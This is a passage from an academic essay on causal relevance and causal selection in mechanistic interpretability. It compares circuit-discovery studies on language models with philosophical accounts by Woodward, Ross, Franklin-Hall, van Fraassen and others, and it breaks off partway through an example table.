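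How much circuits overlap depends partly on what researchers require of them, and much of the variety comes from weak requirements. With a different search method, the least similar pair of circuits from different random starting points had an overlap of 0.06 when circuits only had to favour the right name, and 0.34 when they had to match the full model's probabilities for every possible next word.

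### Rare words and common words

Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, ran the test that best shows whether circuits differ because they answer different questions or because one question has several good answers. In their copying task, a model given a sequence such as "A B C D … A B C" has to continue with "D". They created five conditions by filling the sequences with words from one of four frequency bands, from rare to common, or with a mixture. They then used ACDC to extract three circuits per condition from each of five Pythia language models, which had between 70 million and 1.4 billion parameters, for a total of 75 circuits.

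The circuits seemed to show that the models process rare and common words differently. In the four larger models, circuits for rare words had more connections. In all five models, circuits from the same frequency band overlapped more than circuits from different bands. The difference was small (0.013 to 0.032 on a scale from 0 to 1) but statistically reliable.

If rare words had their own mechanism, the connections found only with rare words should help mainly with rare words. Makou and colleagues started with the connections common to all five conditions, added those specific to one condition, and measured the gain in accuracy. In the largest model, accuracy rose by 76 percentage points on the condition the added connections came from and by 73 points on the others. Across the five models, the gain on the other conditions was 81% to 97% of the gain on the original one. When they copied the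 model's internal state from a prompt in one band to a prompt in another, the output followed the copied state at least 94% of the time in every model above 70 million parameters.

One result still looked like specialisation. In the largest model, rare-word circuits reached 92.1% accuracy on common words, while common-word circuits reached only 71.7% on rare ones. This is probably because the rare-word circuits are larger and contain most of the connections in the common-word circuits. On a second task, subject–verb agreement, circuits for rarer words were not consistently larger, and the asymmetry reversed in four of the five models.

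A failure to find specialisation means little unless the test can detect it. Makou and colleagues therefore trained small transformers on a task with two rules. After one cue word, the model had to copy from the prompt, and after another it had to ignore the prompt and answer from a memorised table. In six of these models, separate ablations confirmed that copying depended on attention heads and the memorised answers on MLP layers. The same procedure then gave very different results from those for word frequency:

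| | Word-frequency conditions | Two rules |
|---|---|---|
| Overlap within a condition | 0.39 to 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Overlap between conditions | 0.37 to 0.76 | 0.21 |
| Share of the gain that carries over to another condition | 81% to 97% | about −6% |

Connections specific to one rule did not help with the other. We would expect this pattern if different questions had different answers, but the frequency bands did not show it. The control used small models with deliberately separate mechanisms, so the test could still miss a subtler specialisation in a pretrained model.

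The differences between bands therefore come mostly from the search. Even within one band, only 21% to 27% of connections appeared in all three extractions from the largest model, though each circuit worked about as well on another extraction's data as on its own. Connections that appeared in all five conditions recovered a share of the circuit's accuracy that ranged from 71% in the smallest model to 14% in the largest. But connections that appeared in at least three of the five recovered at least 99% in every model above 70 million parameters.

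In the toy network, the strict intersection can fail where a majority vote succeeds. The circuits {A, B} and {A, C} share only A, which closes just 60% of the gap on its own. If three of five searches return {A, B} and two return {A, C}, a majority vote keeps A and B, which together close the whole gap. This doesn't make B more relevant than C, because both circuits work and chance can decide which one the searches return more often.

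A looser scoring method would have hidden the weakness of the strict intersection. Many researchers keep all outgoing connections of any component that has at least one connection in the circuit. With this method, the strict intersection's accuracy was 22 to 85 percentage points higher than when Makou and colleagues kept only the connections that ACDC had selected. The looser method added back many of the routes on which the circuits differed.

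Makou and colleagues conclude from these results that circuit extraction is unstable and that multiple good circuits exist. They leave open whether the model itself contains several independent pathways, because testing this would require ablating several circuits together.

### When analysts choose different settings

In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) varied the method instead of the inputs. The European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to document "the general logic of the AI system". Mahale asked whether two competent analysts who based this documentation on circuits would submit compatible statements.

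The test case was again GPT-2 small on the indirect-object task. Mahale combined published options for the search objective, type of ablation, corrupted input, metric, threshold, prompt wording and random seed. Of 15,840 combinations, 7,561 produced a circuit. A fixed program turned each circuit into a short statement of whether early, middle or late layers dominated and whether the circuit was sparse, moderate or distributed. If n_c combinations lead to statement c and N is the total, the probability that two different combinations disagree is

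F = 1 − Σ n_c(n_c − 1) / (N(N − 1))

F was 73.2%. The most common statement (41.1%) located the behaviour in early layers, and the next most common (28.5%) located it in late layers.

Much of the disagreement came from differences in circuit size, which ranged from 10 to 10,000 connections. Among circuits of equal size, F fell to about 27%, compared with 42% for random circuits of the same sizes. The discovered circuits therefore carry some information about the model, but the results varied a lot with size. Up to 200 connections, discovered circuits disagreed between 34% and 58% of the time and random ones between 64% and 73%. Between 500 and 2,000 connections, the random circuits were more consistent, because a random set of that size touches almost every component. Circuits of 5,000 connections or more all led to the same statement, whether discovered or random.

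Most of the settings Mahale varied, such as the type of ablation and the metric, are part of the question. Requiring everyone to use the same metric lowered F to 59.4%, while fixing the seed, which selects the prompts, lowered it by only about a tenth of a percentage point, so sampling was not the main source of disagreement. The figure of 73.2% is good evidence that asking for "the general logic" of a system is too vague to get consistent answers from circuit analysis. It is much weaker evidence about how many answers would remain if regulators made the question precise.

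Mahale also tested whether the circuits are interchangeable, as Makou and colleagues had found theirs to be. On average, two circuits were both right or both wrong on 60% of sentences. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.015. Mahale concludes that the circuits do not all implement the same mechanism.

This is convincing for the whole collection but not for its more accurate circuits. A third of the circuits have only ten connections, and the lowest accuracy is about 51%, so many of them are close to guessing and should agree little more than chance predicts. The highest accuracy is 95%. Two circuits that accurate, with unrelated mistakes, would agree on 0.95² + 0.05² = 90.5% of sentences by chance alone, which leaves little room for the further agreement that kappa measures. A low kappa then shows that their few mistakes fall on different sentences,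 not that they reach their right answers in different ways.

### A family of circuits, or no fact at all

One response to these results is to attribute relevance to the family of all circuits that meet a stated standard (an equivalence class) rather than to single connections. Each component then has a definite place in the family. In the toy network, the smallest circuits that restore the clean output are {A, B} and {A, C}. A is in both, B and C are substitutes for each other, and K is in neither. Anyone who knows the network's equation will agree on these roles. The question of whether B or C is the relevant one has no answer, but no fact is missing. The same is true when two rocks hit a bottle together and someone asks which one broke it.

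The more sceptical response is that no fact determines which parts are relevant. This would be right if so many circuits explained the behaviour that every connection belonged to at least one of them and no connection belonged to all. Knowing that a connection belonged to some circuit would then be as uninformative as knowing that it passed Woodward's test. The 20 sheaves for the indirect-object task already include about 23% of GPT-2 small's connections, and further searches would add more.

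However, the size of the family depends on the standard a circuit has to meet. The family is huge if a circuit only has to output the right name while everything else is set to zero. It is smaller if the circuit has to match the model's full output, or if removing it has to destroy the behaviour. Circuits in the same network can also belong to different families, as the circuits for copying and the circuits for the memorised table did in the small network of the two-rule experiment.

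Members of a family can also share more than a comparison of whole lists suggests. In the *Lion King* riddle, Yavuz checked four different groups of four neurons in Qwen3-1.7B, and each group changed the model's answer to "Simba". All four groups contained the same two neurons.

For the tasks studied so far, the family of circuits is therefore the better account of what the experiments found. Reporting it requires researchers to state the standard as part of the question and to say which components are substitutes. For the toy network, the complete answer is "A, with either B or C". An engineer who wanted to disable the behaviour would need to know about C, which the answer "A and B" leaves out.

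A family defined by performance may still contain circuits that work by different algorithms, as the three-connection sheaf probably does. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) propose a stricter standard, under which two interpretations are equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. To test this for two networks, they make variants of each by altering components outside its circuit. They then check whether a network's representations resemble those of its own variants more than those of the other network. If there is no systematic difference, the two networks count as sharing an interpretation, even if that interpretation is unknown.

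Researchers tested the method on networks built to detect whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 once. Four of the networks' algorithms sorted the list and two counted. On a scale where 1 means indistinguishable, pairs of networks with different sorting algorithms averaged 0.43, while pairs of a sorting and a counting network averaged 0.01. On the indirect-object task, models scored far higher when compared within the GPT-2 or Pythia family than across the two families, where the average was 0.13. This agrees with earlier work that found different circuits in the two families. The method can therefore detect a difference in algorithm between networks that give the same answers. But researchers have to know which components lie outside the circuit before they can make the variants, so a mistake about the circuit's boundary would affect the comparison.

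## Causes and background conditions

A published circuit includes only some of the components that are causally relevant to a behaviour. Choosing which to include is a form of causal selection, like calling the match the cause of a fire and the dry leaves a background condition. If this selection follows no principle, a list of the components "responsible" for a behaviour may reflect the researchers' choices more than the network.

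In *A System of Logic*, John Stuart Mill denied that the distinction between causes and conditions has any "scientific ground" and complained of the "capricious manner" in which people draw it. David Lewis took the same attitude in 1973. Woodward quotes him declining to theorise about how people select causes from among the conditions: "I have nothing to say about these principles of invidious discrimination".

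The legal theorists H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré disagreed, arguing in *Causation in the Law* (1959) that people select as the cause whatever is abnormal in the circumstances. After a forest fire, we mention the dropped cigarette and not the oxygen, because forests always contain oxygen. If a fire breaks out in a factory that normally keeps oxygen out, we mention the oxygen, even though the chemistry is the same.

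### Rare events and broken rules

"Abnormal" can mean unusual or forbidden, and experiments suggest that both matter. In one story, a receptionist keeps pens for the administrative assistants, while professors are supposed to buy their own. An assistant and a professor each take a pen, leaving the receptionist without one when she needs to write down an important message. Participants tend to say that the professor caused the problem, but less so if the rules allow professors to take pens too. In another version, professors always take pens and assistants never do, although only assistants are allowed to. Participants still tend to name the professor, so breaking a rule can matter more than doing something unusual.

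In *Normality and actual causal strength*, Icard, Kominsky and Knobe (2017) tested whether the pattern changes when either cause alone would have been enough. In one of their stories, Suzy and Billy enter a room together and set off a motion detector. Some participants read that the detector needs two people, and others read that it needs only one. The researchers also varied whether Billy was supposed to be in the room. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how strongly they agreed that Billy caused the detector to go off.

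The first experiment used four stories about rules and had 426 participants in the final analysis. The second used four stories about likely and unlikely events and had 370. These are the average ratings of the cause that varied:

| | Abnormal cause | Normal cause |
|---|---|---|
| Rules, both causes needed | 5.61 | 3.37 |
| Rules, either cause enough | 3.25 | 4.18 |
| Frequency, both causes needed | 5.58 | 4.58 |
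| Frequency, either cause enough | 3.89 | 4.67 |

People rate an abnormal cause as more causal when the outcome needs both causes, and as less causal when either is enough. Blame alone cannot explain this reversal, because the same person breaks the same rule in both cases.

### A measure of causal strength

Icard and colleagues explain the ratings by a simple model of how people imagine alternatives. To judge a cause C, someone imagines situations in which C is absent or present, in proportion to how normal each is. If C is absent in the imagined situation, the person checks whether the effect would have failed to occur with the other cause as it actually was. If C is present, the person checks whether the effect would occur even if the other cause had been different. The strength of C is the proportion of checks that count in its favour:

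strength of C = P(C = 0) × N + P(C = 1) × S

N measures how necessary C was and S how reliably C is sufficient. Let A be the other cause, and suppose that both causes and the effect actually occurred. If the effect needs both causes, N is 1 and S is P(A), because C works only when A is there too. If either cause is enough, N is 0 and S is 1. The formula then reduces to

both needed: 1 − P(C) + P(C) × P(A)
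either enough: P(C)

Suppose one cause has a probability of 0.1 and the other 0.9. When both are needed, the rare cause scores 1 − 0.1 + 0.09 = 0.99 and the common one 1 − 0.9 + 0.09 = 0.19. When either is enough, the rare cause scores 0.1 and the common one 0.9.

The formula also implies that a cause's rating can change when only the other cause becomes more or less normal. In an earlier experiment, Alex wins a game by getting both heads on a coin and a high enough total on two dice. If the total must exceed 2, the dice succeed 35 times in 36, and the coin scores 0.99. If it must exceed 11, they succeed once in 36, and the coin scores only 0.51. As the formula predicts, participants were less inclined to say that Alex won because of the coin when the dice roll was unlikely. When either success was enough to win, the likelihood of the dice roll did not affect their judgement of the coin,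 which the formula also predicts.

These experiments support the direction of the predicted differences more than their size. The scores of 0.1 and 0.9 are far apart, but in the stories where either cause was enough, the average ratings differed by less than one point on a seven-point scale.

The same calculation applies to the toy network, where m = 3A + 2·max(B, C) + 4K − 5 and the answer is right if m is positive. Suppose that A is 1 on 10% of inputs, K is 1 on 90%, and B and C are always 0. A right answer then needs both A and K, so A's strength is 0.99 and K's is 0.19. Zero ablation still ranks K above A, but resampling agrees with the strength measure. When both are 1, resampling A lowers m by an average of 2.7 (3 × 0.9), while resampling K lowers it by an average of 0.4 (4 × 0.1). A researcher who resamples therefore treats K more like a background condition, perhaps unintentionally.

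### Three reasons to select a cause

In *What Explains Causal Selection?* (late 2025), Woodward argues that causal selection follows patterns that make sense if people are trying to answer particular questions. On his view, selection is not arbitrary, and it does not threaten the objectivity of causal claims in general.

One possible rationale, the one behind the strength measure, is that a good cause combines necessity with sufficiency. Both matter to causal reasoning, but they can be combined in other ways. Judea Pearl's earlier combination weights them differently and makes the wrong prediction when either cause alone is enough to produce the effect. Woodward would like a better explanation of why the newer weights work.

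People may also select as the cause whichever factor is the best point of intervention. Supplying a match is a better way to start a fire than supplying dry leaves, because the leaves will probably be there anyway. Removing either one prevents the fire, so the match is at least as good a target for both aims. When either of two diseases is enough to kill, preventing the more common one saves more people, which fits the finding that people rate common causes higher in such cases.

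Woodward's third candidate is attribution, which comes from the psychologist Patricia Cheng. If two diseases produce the same symptoms and a doctor doesn't know which one a patient has, the more common disease is the better guess. The same reasoning applies to the match and the leaves if people ask why a fire would fail to start. Either a missing match or a lack of dry leaves would prevent it, but matches are missing more often, so a missing match is the better guess.

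The first two rationales can disagree. Malnutrition may kill someone only in combination with an infection, but many infections could play that role. If, to use invented numbers, malnutrition has a probability of 0.3 and the infection that occurred has a probability of 0.01, the strength measure gives the infection 0.99 and malnutrition 0.70. But treating malnutrition protects the patient against all the infections, while preventing one infection leaves the patient exposed to the rest. Woodward thinks there is a good case for selecting malnutrition as the cause, even if many people would choose the infection.

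On the toy network's original clean input, where all four components are 1, K corresponds to malnutrition. The answer is right if K is 1 and at least one of A, B and C is 1. Removing A leaves the answer right because B and C are still 1, but removing K makes it wrong. An engineer who wants to stop the model from giving the right answer should therefore target K, even if K is active on almost every input and looks like a background condition.

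One experiment is hard for all these accounts to explain. Tobias Gerstenberg and Thomas Icard showed people animations in which a ball goes through a gate only if two other balls both get past their blockers. When both were blocked, either block was enough to explain the failure, so the accounts predict that people would select the more usual one. Instead, people chose each about half the time. Woodward points out that the intervention account fits if people were looking for a way to reproduce the failure, since either block would do that. This is possible, but the account is hard to test if its defenders can attribute a different aim to people to suit each result.

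### Relevance before selection

Woodward's main point about objectivity is that selecting a cause presupposes a non-selective notion of causal relevance. We can ask why people choose the match over the leaves only if we already count both as relevant to the fire. Some causal judgements also seem not to depend on normality at all. How likely a poison is to kill someone who swallows it does not depend on how often people swallow it. Whose rock broke the bottle in the earlier case of pre-emption does not depend on what is normal either.

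Adam Morris and colleagues see relevance and selection as a single process that gives each factor a graded score. In their example, the colour of a camper's shirt scores zero for a forest fire, the oxygen scores low and the match scores high. The strength measure shows a difficulty with this view. Icard and colleagues leave the exact definition of S open, and the simplest one they mention is the probability of the effect after C is set to 1. If the camper wears a red shirt with probability 0.9 and fires have a probability of 0.09, the shirt scores 0.9 × 0.09, or about 0.08, although it has nothing to do with the fire. Another definition they mention avoids this by measuring how often adding the shirt would start a fire where there was none, but this already tests whether the shirt makes a difference. Icard and colleagues' experiments do not face this problem because their stories tell participants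 which factors are causes.

A gardener who kills some plants by failing to water them is a harder case for Woodward. The Queen also failed to water them, but nobody says that she killed them. Jonathan Bebb and Helen Beebee worry that if both omissions stand in the same natural relation to the deaths, and people are right to name only the gardener as a cause, then our concept of causation includes social norms. Woodward replies that a single concept doesn't have to answer both "Would watering by this person have saved the plants?" and "Whose omission should we single out?" Only the answer to the second question depends on who was supposed to water them.

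This reply helps objectivists about relevance, who can say that the facts about interventions fix the full list of causes before anyone selects from it. But it also limits what they can say about circuits, because the full list includes nearly every component, and any short list is mostly the result of selection.

### Stability and specificity

If selecting causes has a rationale, some properties of a causal relation should make it a better candidate for selection. In *Causal Control*, Ross looks for these properties in medicine, where doctors agree that a lack of vitamin C causes scurvy and that a particular bacterium causes tuberculosis. According to Ross, doctors reach these conclusions in three steps. First, they set a contrast, usually between having the disease and not having it. Second, they keep only factors for which some intervention would change a living patient from one state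 to the other. Oxygen fails this test for scurvy because patients need it to stay alive whether or not they have the disease. Third, they choose among the remaining factors by the kind of control each one gives.

Control is better when it is more specific, probable, and stable. It is specific if the same factor accounts for all or most cases of the disease. It is probable if changing the factor is likely to produce the desired result. A light switch that works 99% of the time gives more probable control than one that works 60% of the time. Control is stable if it continues to hold when other circumstances change. If vitamin C prevented scurvy only in people with brown hair who lived in Florida, its control would be unstable. Lack of sleep makes people more susceptible to flu, but doctors select the virus as the cause because targeting it gives more specific, probable, and stable control.

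Stability depends on which circumstances we consider. Ross considers only the genetic and environmental conditions that occur among actual patients, since doctors want to control disease in those conditions. For a language model, the corresponding conditions might be different names, sentence structures or kinds of text. An attention head that helps choose the right name in a story but not in an email gives less stable control than one that helps in both.

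Waters and Woodward use "specificity" in a different sense, which philosophers call fine-grained causal specificity. A cause has this kind of specificity if it can take many values and each produces a different value of the effect. A dimmer has more of it than an ordinary light switch. In a cell, different DNA sequences produce different RNA sequences, while the enzyme that copies DNA into RNA is needed for all of them but does not vary in the same way. The name movers in GPT-2 small rank highly by this standard because a different name passing through them raises a different logit, but K does not rank highly because it can only be on or off.

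Stability and fine-grained specificity are reasons to rank one cause above another, but neither is required for something to be a cause. A one-off remark can cause an argument even if it would have been harmless on any other day, and an on-off switch causes a light to come on even though it has only two settings. A component can also do well on one property and badly on the other. For example, one that is needed on every kind of text may give very stable control over whether the model works at all but almost none over which name it produces.

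### The most stability for the least description

In *Explaining Causal Selection with Explanatory Causal Economy*, Franklin-Hall seeks a principle that explains causal selection without first specifying a population or contrast. On this account, a good explanation gives the most benefit for the least cost. The cost is the amount of information the explanation contains, measured by how many possible states of the world it rules out. The benefit is a stability boost, which is how much more often the event would happen across nearby possibilities if the cited factor were guaranteed.

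An example with invented numbers shows how this separates the forest from the factory. In 100 slightly different versions of the forest, a cigarette falls in 10 and oxygen is present in all 100, so there are 10 fires. Guaranteeing the cigarette raises the number of fires by 90, to 100, while guaranteeing oxygen changes nothing. In 100 versions of the factory, there is a spark in 90, oxygen in 10, and both in 9, so there are 9 fires. Guaranteeing oxygen raises the number by 81, to 90, while guaranteeing a spark raises it only to 10. Both factors can also be described briefly, without listing individual oxygen molecules.

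Franklin-Hall objects to accounts that make the selection of causes relative to a population or framework. People say that a brick, not the absence of a wall, broke a window, without mentioning any population. A philosopher could answer that the population was implicit, but some population can be found to fit almost any verdict, so this answer makes the theory nearly impossible to refute. It also doesn't explain why people usually choose the populations they do.

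The objection has less force against patching experiments, because researchers write down the dataset and replacement values before they run the model, so they cannot change the population afterwards to fit the result. Causal economy does not remove the choice entirely, because the boost depends on a set of nearby possibilities, and Franklin-Hall takes no position on whether that set is objectively special. For example, a component that registers "a name comes next" gives no boost if the nearby versions of a prompt differ only in their names, since it is active in all of them, but it may give a large boost if they include computer code.

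### When causes shape the question

Ross treats the choice of goal as a practical matter, but holds that once people have set a goal, the facts determine which causes serve it. *Causal selection in context* challenges this division. Scientists often choose their goals based on which causes they already know how to control, so the causes they select also influence the questions they ask.

Genetics is the main example. People with phenylketonuria, an inherited disease, cannot properly break down phenylalanine, a substance in food. The severity of their symptoms varies finely with how much of it they eat, and much less regularly with which mutations they have. If geneticists select causes for their fine-grained specificity, diet should be a leading cause of how severe the disease is. Yet people generally think of it as a genetic disease. Tadpoles also grow to different sizes in response to small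 differences in the number of predators around them, so an environmental cause can have fine-grained specificity too.

Doctors also cite diet as a cause of the disease, which makes the example less decisive. Ross uses the same disease to illustrate how medicine selects two interacting causes. The broader argument does not depend on this example. Geneticists developed tools for changing DNA and used them to produce successful explanations, which encouraged more questions of the same kind. Philosophers who then survey successful explanations to learn what makes a good cause are using a biased sample.

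Interpretability may have a similar bias. Many of its best-known results concern the indirect-object task, which suits activation patching unusually well because two nearly identical sentences have different one-word answers. A behaviour that takes several paragraphs to appear is harder to study with patching, so researchers know less about which components they would select for it. This is a reason to be cautious about general claims that heads or neurons are the important components. It does not show that researchers' existing answers are subjective, since experimental results can still differ from what the designers expected.

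### Components that every task needs

A component that a model needs for almost every task is like oxygen. It is causally relevant to each task, but naming it does little to explain how the model performs any one of them. The near-constant neurons in Yavuz's capital-city experiment were like this. Researchers have to compare circuits for different tasks to find out how common the problem is.

Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, identified circuits for six tasks, including addition, logic puzzles, indirect object identification and school science questions, in five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters. They scored each model's parts on 1,000 examples per task, using two fast approximations to activation patching (EAP-IG and RelP). For each example they kept the top-scoring 10% of parts. A task's circuit consisted of the parts kept for at least half of its examples.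 They built one set of circuits from attention heads and whole MLP layers, and another from single MLP neurons.

They then set each circuit to zero and measured the drop in accuracy on every task. The specificity gap is the drop on a task from removing its own circuit, minus the average drop on that task from removing each of the other five. The gap should be large if the circuits are specific to their tasks.

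| | Heads and layers, EAP-IG | Heads and layers, RelP | Neurons, EAP-IG | Neurons, RelP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median share of an example's circuit that is in the task's circuit | 88.6% | 78.4% | 3.9% | 4.5% |
| Specificity gap, in percentage points | 0.7 | 5.4 | 29.4 | 26.8 |

Circuits of heads and layers are consistent across examples, but removing a task's own circuit hurts performance on that task only slightly more than removing another task's circuit. Circuits of neurons are much more specific to their tasks, but few neurons recur across examples. The indirect-object task is an exception, because removing its neuron circuit did not affect accuracy on that task.

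For most tasks, removing the circuit of heads and layers did more damage than removing a random set of the same size and composition. This comparison alone gives good evidence that the circuit matters to the task, but no evidence that it matters to that task in particular. Li and Subramani apply this point to earlier work that found a 78% overlap between the heads in GPT-2 Medium's circuits for indirect objects and for naming the colours of objects. The overlap may mean that the two tasks share an algorithm, or only that the model needs those heads for many tasks.

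In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 components belonged to all six EAP-IG circuits: 14 MLP layers and three attention heads. One head attended 7.9 times as much to the marker at the start of the text as to the rest of the prompt. The other two attended to whichever words mattered for the task. These heads look general-purpose, as we would expect of background conditions.

The MLP layers are harder to classify. Two tasks can depend on the same layer but on different neurons within it. This probably happens often, because the circuits found at the level of single neurons hardly overlap between tasks. Calling the whole layer a background condition would then lump together neurons that both tasks need and neurons that only one needs. The specificity gap can also be small because removing either circuit damages the model so badly that it fails at everything.

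A circuit of heads and layers can be specific to one task, as with addition. Li and Subramani separated the components that two tasks' circuits share from those that only one circuit contains. When they removed the components found only in the addition circuit, the models lost 95% of their accuracy on addition and 25% on the other tasks. For every other task, the shared components mattered most.

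The scoring method also affects which components look like background. EAP-IG circuits of heads and layers for two different tasks had an average overlap of 0.56, where 1 means identical. EAP-IG and RelP circuits for the same task had an overlap of only 0.23. A component that appears in all six EAP-IG circuits may therefore be necessary for every task, or it may be one that EAP-IG tends to score highly. Removing that component alone and testing all six tasks would help show which.

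## Whether the purpose of an explanation fixes what is relevant

The rankings of components in a neural network seem to support strong pragmatism, the view that interests help to fix relevance even for a fully stated question, because those rankings change with so many of the researcher's decisions. The argument goes like this:

1. A ranking or short list of relevant components depends on choices of outcome, comparison value, background, units and standard of inclusion.
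2. Nothing in the network settles these choices.
3. The researcher's interests do settle them.
4. So the researcher's interests fix which components are relevant.

### Relative and still objective

The toy network, where m = 3A + 2·max(B, C) + 4K − 5, supports the claim that rankings depend on choices. But all four of its components pass Woodward's yes-or-no test, so the argument applies at most to rankings and short lists.

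The network does mostly leave these choices open. The architecture excludes some candidates, such as a head whose output cannot reach the prediction. Records of how people use a model could supply a population of inputs, but someone would still have to decide to use those records.

Interests are only one source of the choices. Researchers also take their metric from a benchmark or their ablation from an earlier paper. People with opposed interests can make the same choice. A developer who wants to protect a behaviour and an attacker who wants to disable it may both ask how much m changes on the clean input if K is set to 0, and for both of them it falls by 4.

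Even if interests settled every choice, the conclusion would be ambiguous, because a fact can be objective and still be relative to something people choose. If a passenger walks forward at 1 metre per second in a train moving at 30, her velocity is 1 relative to the train and 31 relative to the ground. She may think in terms of the train because she wants to reach the dining car, but that does not make the figure 1. Similarly, a researcher's interests may explain why A's noising effect is worth measuring, but they do not make the effect 0.6.

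The dependence runs in this order:

interests → question → answer ← network

Interests affect the answer only by affecting which question is asked. Once the question is fixed, a change of interests makes no difference to the answer, so interests are conditionally irrelevant in Woodward's sense.

The comparison with velocity is imperfect, because physics has a simple rule for converting a velocity from one frame to another, and there is no such rule for rankings. From noising scores of 0.6 for A and 0 for B, C and K, a researcher cannot tell that B and C together account for 0.4 of the gap. Converting one ranking to another requires going back to the network's equation, which determines both rankings.

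To defend their view, strong pragmatists must show that interests settle something a fully stated question leaves open. Van Fraassen's theory of explanation offers a candidate, the relation of relevance.

### When context supplies the relation

For van Fraassen, an explanation is an answer to a why-question. Lloyd and Anderson (1993), in *Empiricism, Objectivity, and Explanation*, set out the theory's formal core. A why-question is a triple

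Q = ⟨P, X, R⟩

where P is the topic (the fact to be explained), X is the contrast class, which contains P and its alternatives, and R is a relevance relation. A proposition is relevant to the question if it bears R to the pair of P and X. Two people can therefore agree on the fact and the contrast but ask different questions, because their contexts supply different relations.

Van Fraassen illustrates this with a story. A guest at a French country house complains that the shadow of a tower spoils the terrace. The owner explains the shadow by the tower's height. He built it 175 feet high because Marie Antoinette would have been 175 years old that year, and the length of the shadow follows from that height and the position of the sun. A maid later explains the height by the shadow. She tells the guest that the owner had killed a woman he loved and vowed that a shadow would cover the terrace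 where he had declared his love, so the tower had to be that high.

An interventionist can accept both explanations without changing the relevance relation, because they cite causes of different things. The owner explained the shadow's length by the tower's height. The maid explained the tower's height by the owner's wish for a long shadow. If she is right, that wish caused him to build it tall. The shadow itself did not cause the tower's height, since removing the shadow with floodlights would not make the tower any shorter.

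A well-known objection is that the theory places no limits on the relevance relation R. Kitcher and Salmon (1987), in *Van Fraassen on Explanation*, consider the question of why John F. Kennedy died on 22 November 1963 rather than on another day that year. If R is astral influence, a true description of the planets' positions is a relevant answer, and astrological theory may even imply the date. With a suitable choice of R, any truth can explain any other. In a language model, R might relate a head to an answer whenever the head's layer number equals the number of letters in the answer, in which case every head in layer 4 would explain "Mary".

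Lloyd and Anderson, following the philosopher Alan Richardson, reply that van Fraassen does limit R. They quote his statement that "no factor is explanatorily relevant unless it is scientifically relevant". Accepted science first determines which factors are candidates, and context then selects among them. Because science does not recognise astral influence, van Fraassen would reject the question about Kennedy. Cani (2016), in *The Pragmatics of explanation*, likewise argues that the objection misunderstands the role of context.

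Hunt (2022), in *Expressivism about explanatory relevance*, finds this reply unsatisfying because the dispute is about what entitles scientists to exclude such relations. Lloyd and Anderson think nobody can appeal to a better authority than current theory. They point out that Kitcher and Salmon themselves reject astrology by the standards of twentieth-century science.

Salmon wanted a firmer basis and took it from Peter Railton's idea of an ideal explanatory text, which contains everything objectively relevant to an event. People's interests determine only which parts of the text they ask for. According to Lloyd and Anderson, this view leads to the same explanatory practice as van Fraassen's theory, so the two differ only over what objectivity is.

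A neural network has something close to the ideal text, because its weights and input determine the result of every possible intervention. We can therefore exclude the rule about letters without relying on the opinion of the scientific community. If we restrict R to relations of difference-making, the remaining options include total effect, direct effect, being needed when everything else is clean, and being enough when everything else is corrupted. Choosing among these is another way to make the question precise. Van Fraassen's theory needs this restriction to answer Kitcher and Salmon, and adopting it makes the theory a version of the question-relative view.

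### Disagreements about what explains

Hunt points out another awkward result of including R in the question. People who disagree about what is relevant would then be asking different questions, yet they often seem to be asking the same question and disagreeing about what could answer it.

The dispute between Newton and Leibniz over gravity looks like a case of this kind. Jansson (2014), in *Causal Theories of Explanation and the Challenge of Explanatory Disagreement*, uses it to argue against causal accounts of explanation. Leibniz denied that the law of gravitation explained the planets' motions, because it gave no acceptable cause for them. Newton admitted he had not found the cause of gravity but still held that he had explained the motions.

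On a causal account, someone who does not know whether a law describes causes should not be sure that it explains anything, which makes Newton's position hard to understand. Woodward replies that the theory determines what would happen to the tides if an intervention doubled the size of the moon's orbit. Jansson answers that it does so only for someone who already reads it causally. With the equations alone, we can calculate the sun's mass from a planet's motion as easily as the motion from the mass. Defenders of causal accounts also cannot simply accept that laws can explain without describing causes. They deny that a flagpole's shadow explains its height because that would run against the direction of causation, and this reason fails if explanations need not be causal.

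Jansson's case shows that people can agree on an outcome and still disagree about what would explain it. The case does not carry over directly to neural networks, where the order of computation shows which way causation runs. But researchers could still disagree about what counts as an explanation. Two researchers might accept every patching result for the name mover heads in GPT-2 small, while only one thinks a list of heads explains anything without an account of the algorithm. They would disagree about explanatory relevance but not about causal relevance.

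Hunt's expressivism is a theory of such disagreements. Expressivists in ethics hold that calling an act wrong expresses an attitude towards it rather than describing a special kind of fact. According to Hunt, judging that a relation is explanatorily relevant expresses acceptance of norms that permit people to answer a kind of why-question by citing it. A judgement about an explanation therefore both describes the world, for example by stating that a cause occurred, and endorses a standard for which facts ought to satisfy the person who asked.

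Hunt is motivated partly by disputes about relevance that seem to make no practical difference. Suppose, for example, that Jane fails to divide 23 strawberries equally among three children. Marc Lange holds that the mathematical fact that 23 is not divisible by 3 explains her failure. Bradford Skow holds that the reasons she failed are the causes, such as her having 23 strawberries, and that the mathematical fact only explains why those causes are reasons. Scientists on either side would make the same predictions about strawberries. Hunt infers that we can make sense of explanatory reasoning without supposing that one side correctly describes a relevance relation in the world.

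Hunt argues that this does not make relevance a matter of taste. The norms people accept include higher-order norms, according to which relevance does not depend on anyone's opinion. Socks would not explain why laptops work even if everyone came to think they did. Hunt also allows that some norms are better than others because they better serve the aims of science, such as prediction and control.

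The purposes involved here are the general aims of science, not those of a particular researcher. Hunt also allows for realism about causation, so a head's effect on a logit can be an ordinary fact even if calling it explanatory expresses a norm. The strawberry argument has less force in interpretability, because many disputes about circuits affect predictions. If one team claims a circuit contains every backup for the name movers and another denies it, the teams expect different results from removing that circuit.

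### Choosing what to tell someone

Strevens, who criticised Woodward's use of variable sets, holds that the explanatory facts are independent of how people communicate them. Harding and colleagues quote his comparison of a philosopher who studies scientists' communicative habits to an astronomer who studies atmospheric distortion in order to see the stars better. They reply that much of what philosophers attribute to the explanatory facts comes from how people communicate. They think explanations have familiar virtues, such as simplicity and the right level of detail, because people try to be helpful when they answer a why-question.

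Their main example is a house fire. Bob knows that the house had a thatched roof and that there had been a drought, but not whether either of these caused the fire. His own roof is also thatched, and he is wondering whether to replace it. He gives equal probability to four causal structures. Replacing the roof is worth 0 to him in all four, and the last column gives the value of keeping it:

| Causal structure | "Because of the thatch" | "Because of the drought" | Value of keeping the roof |
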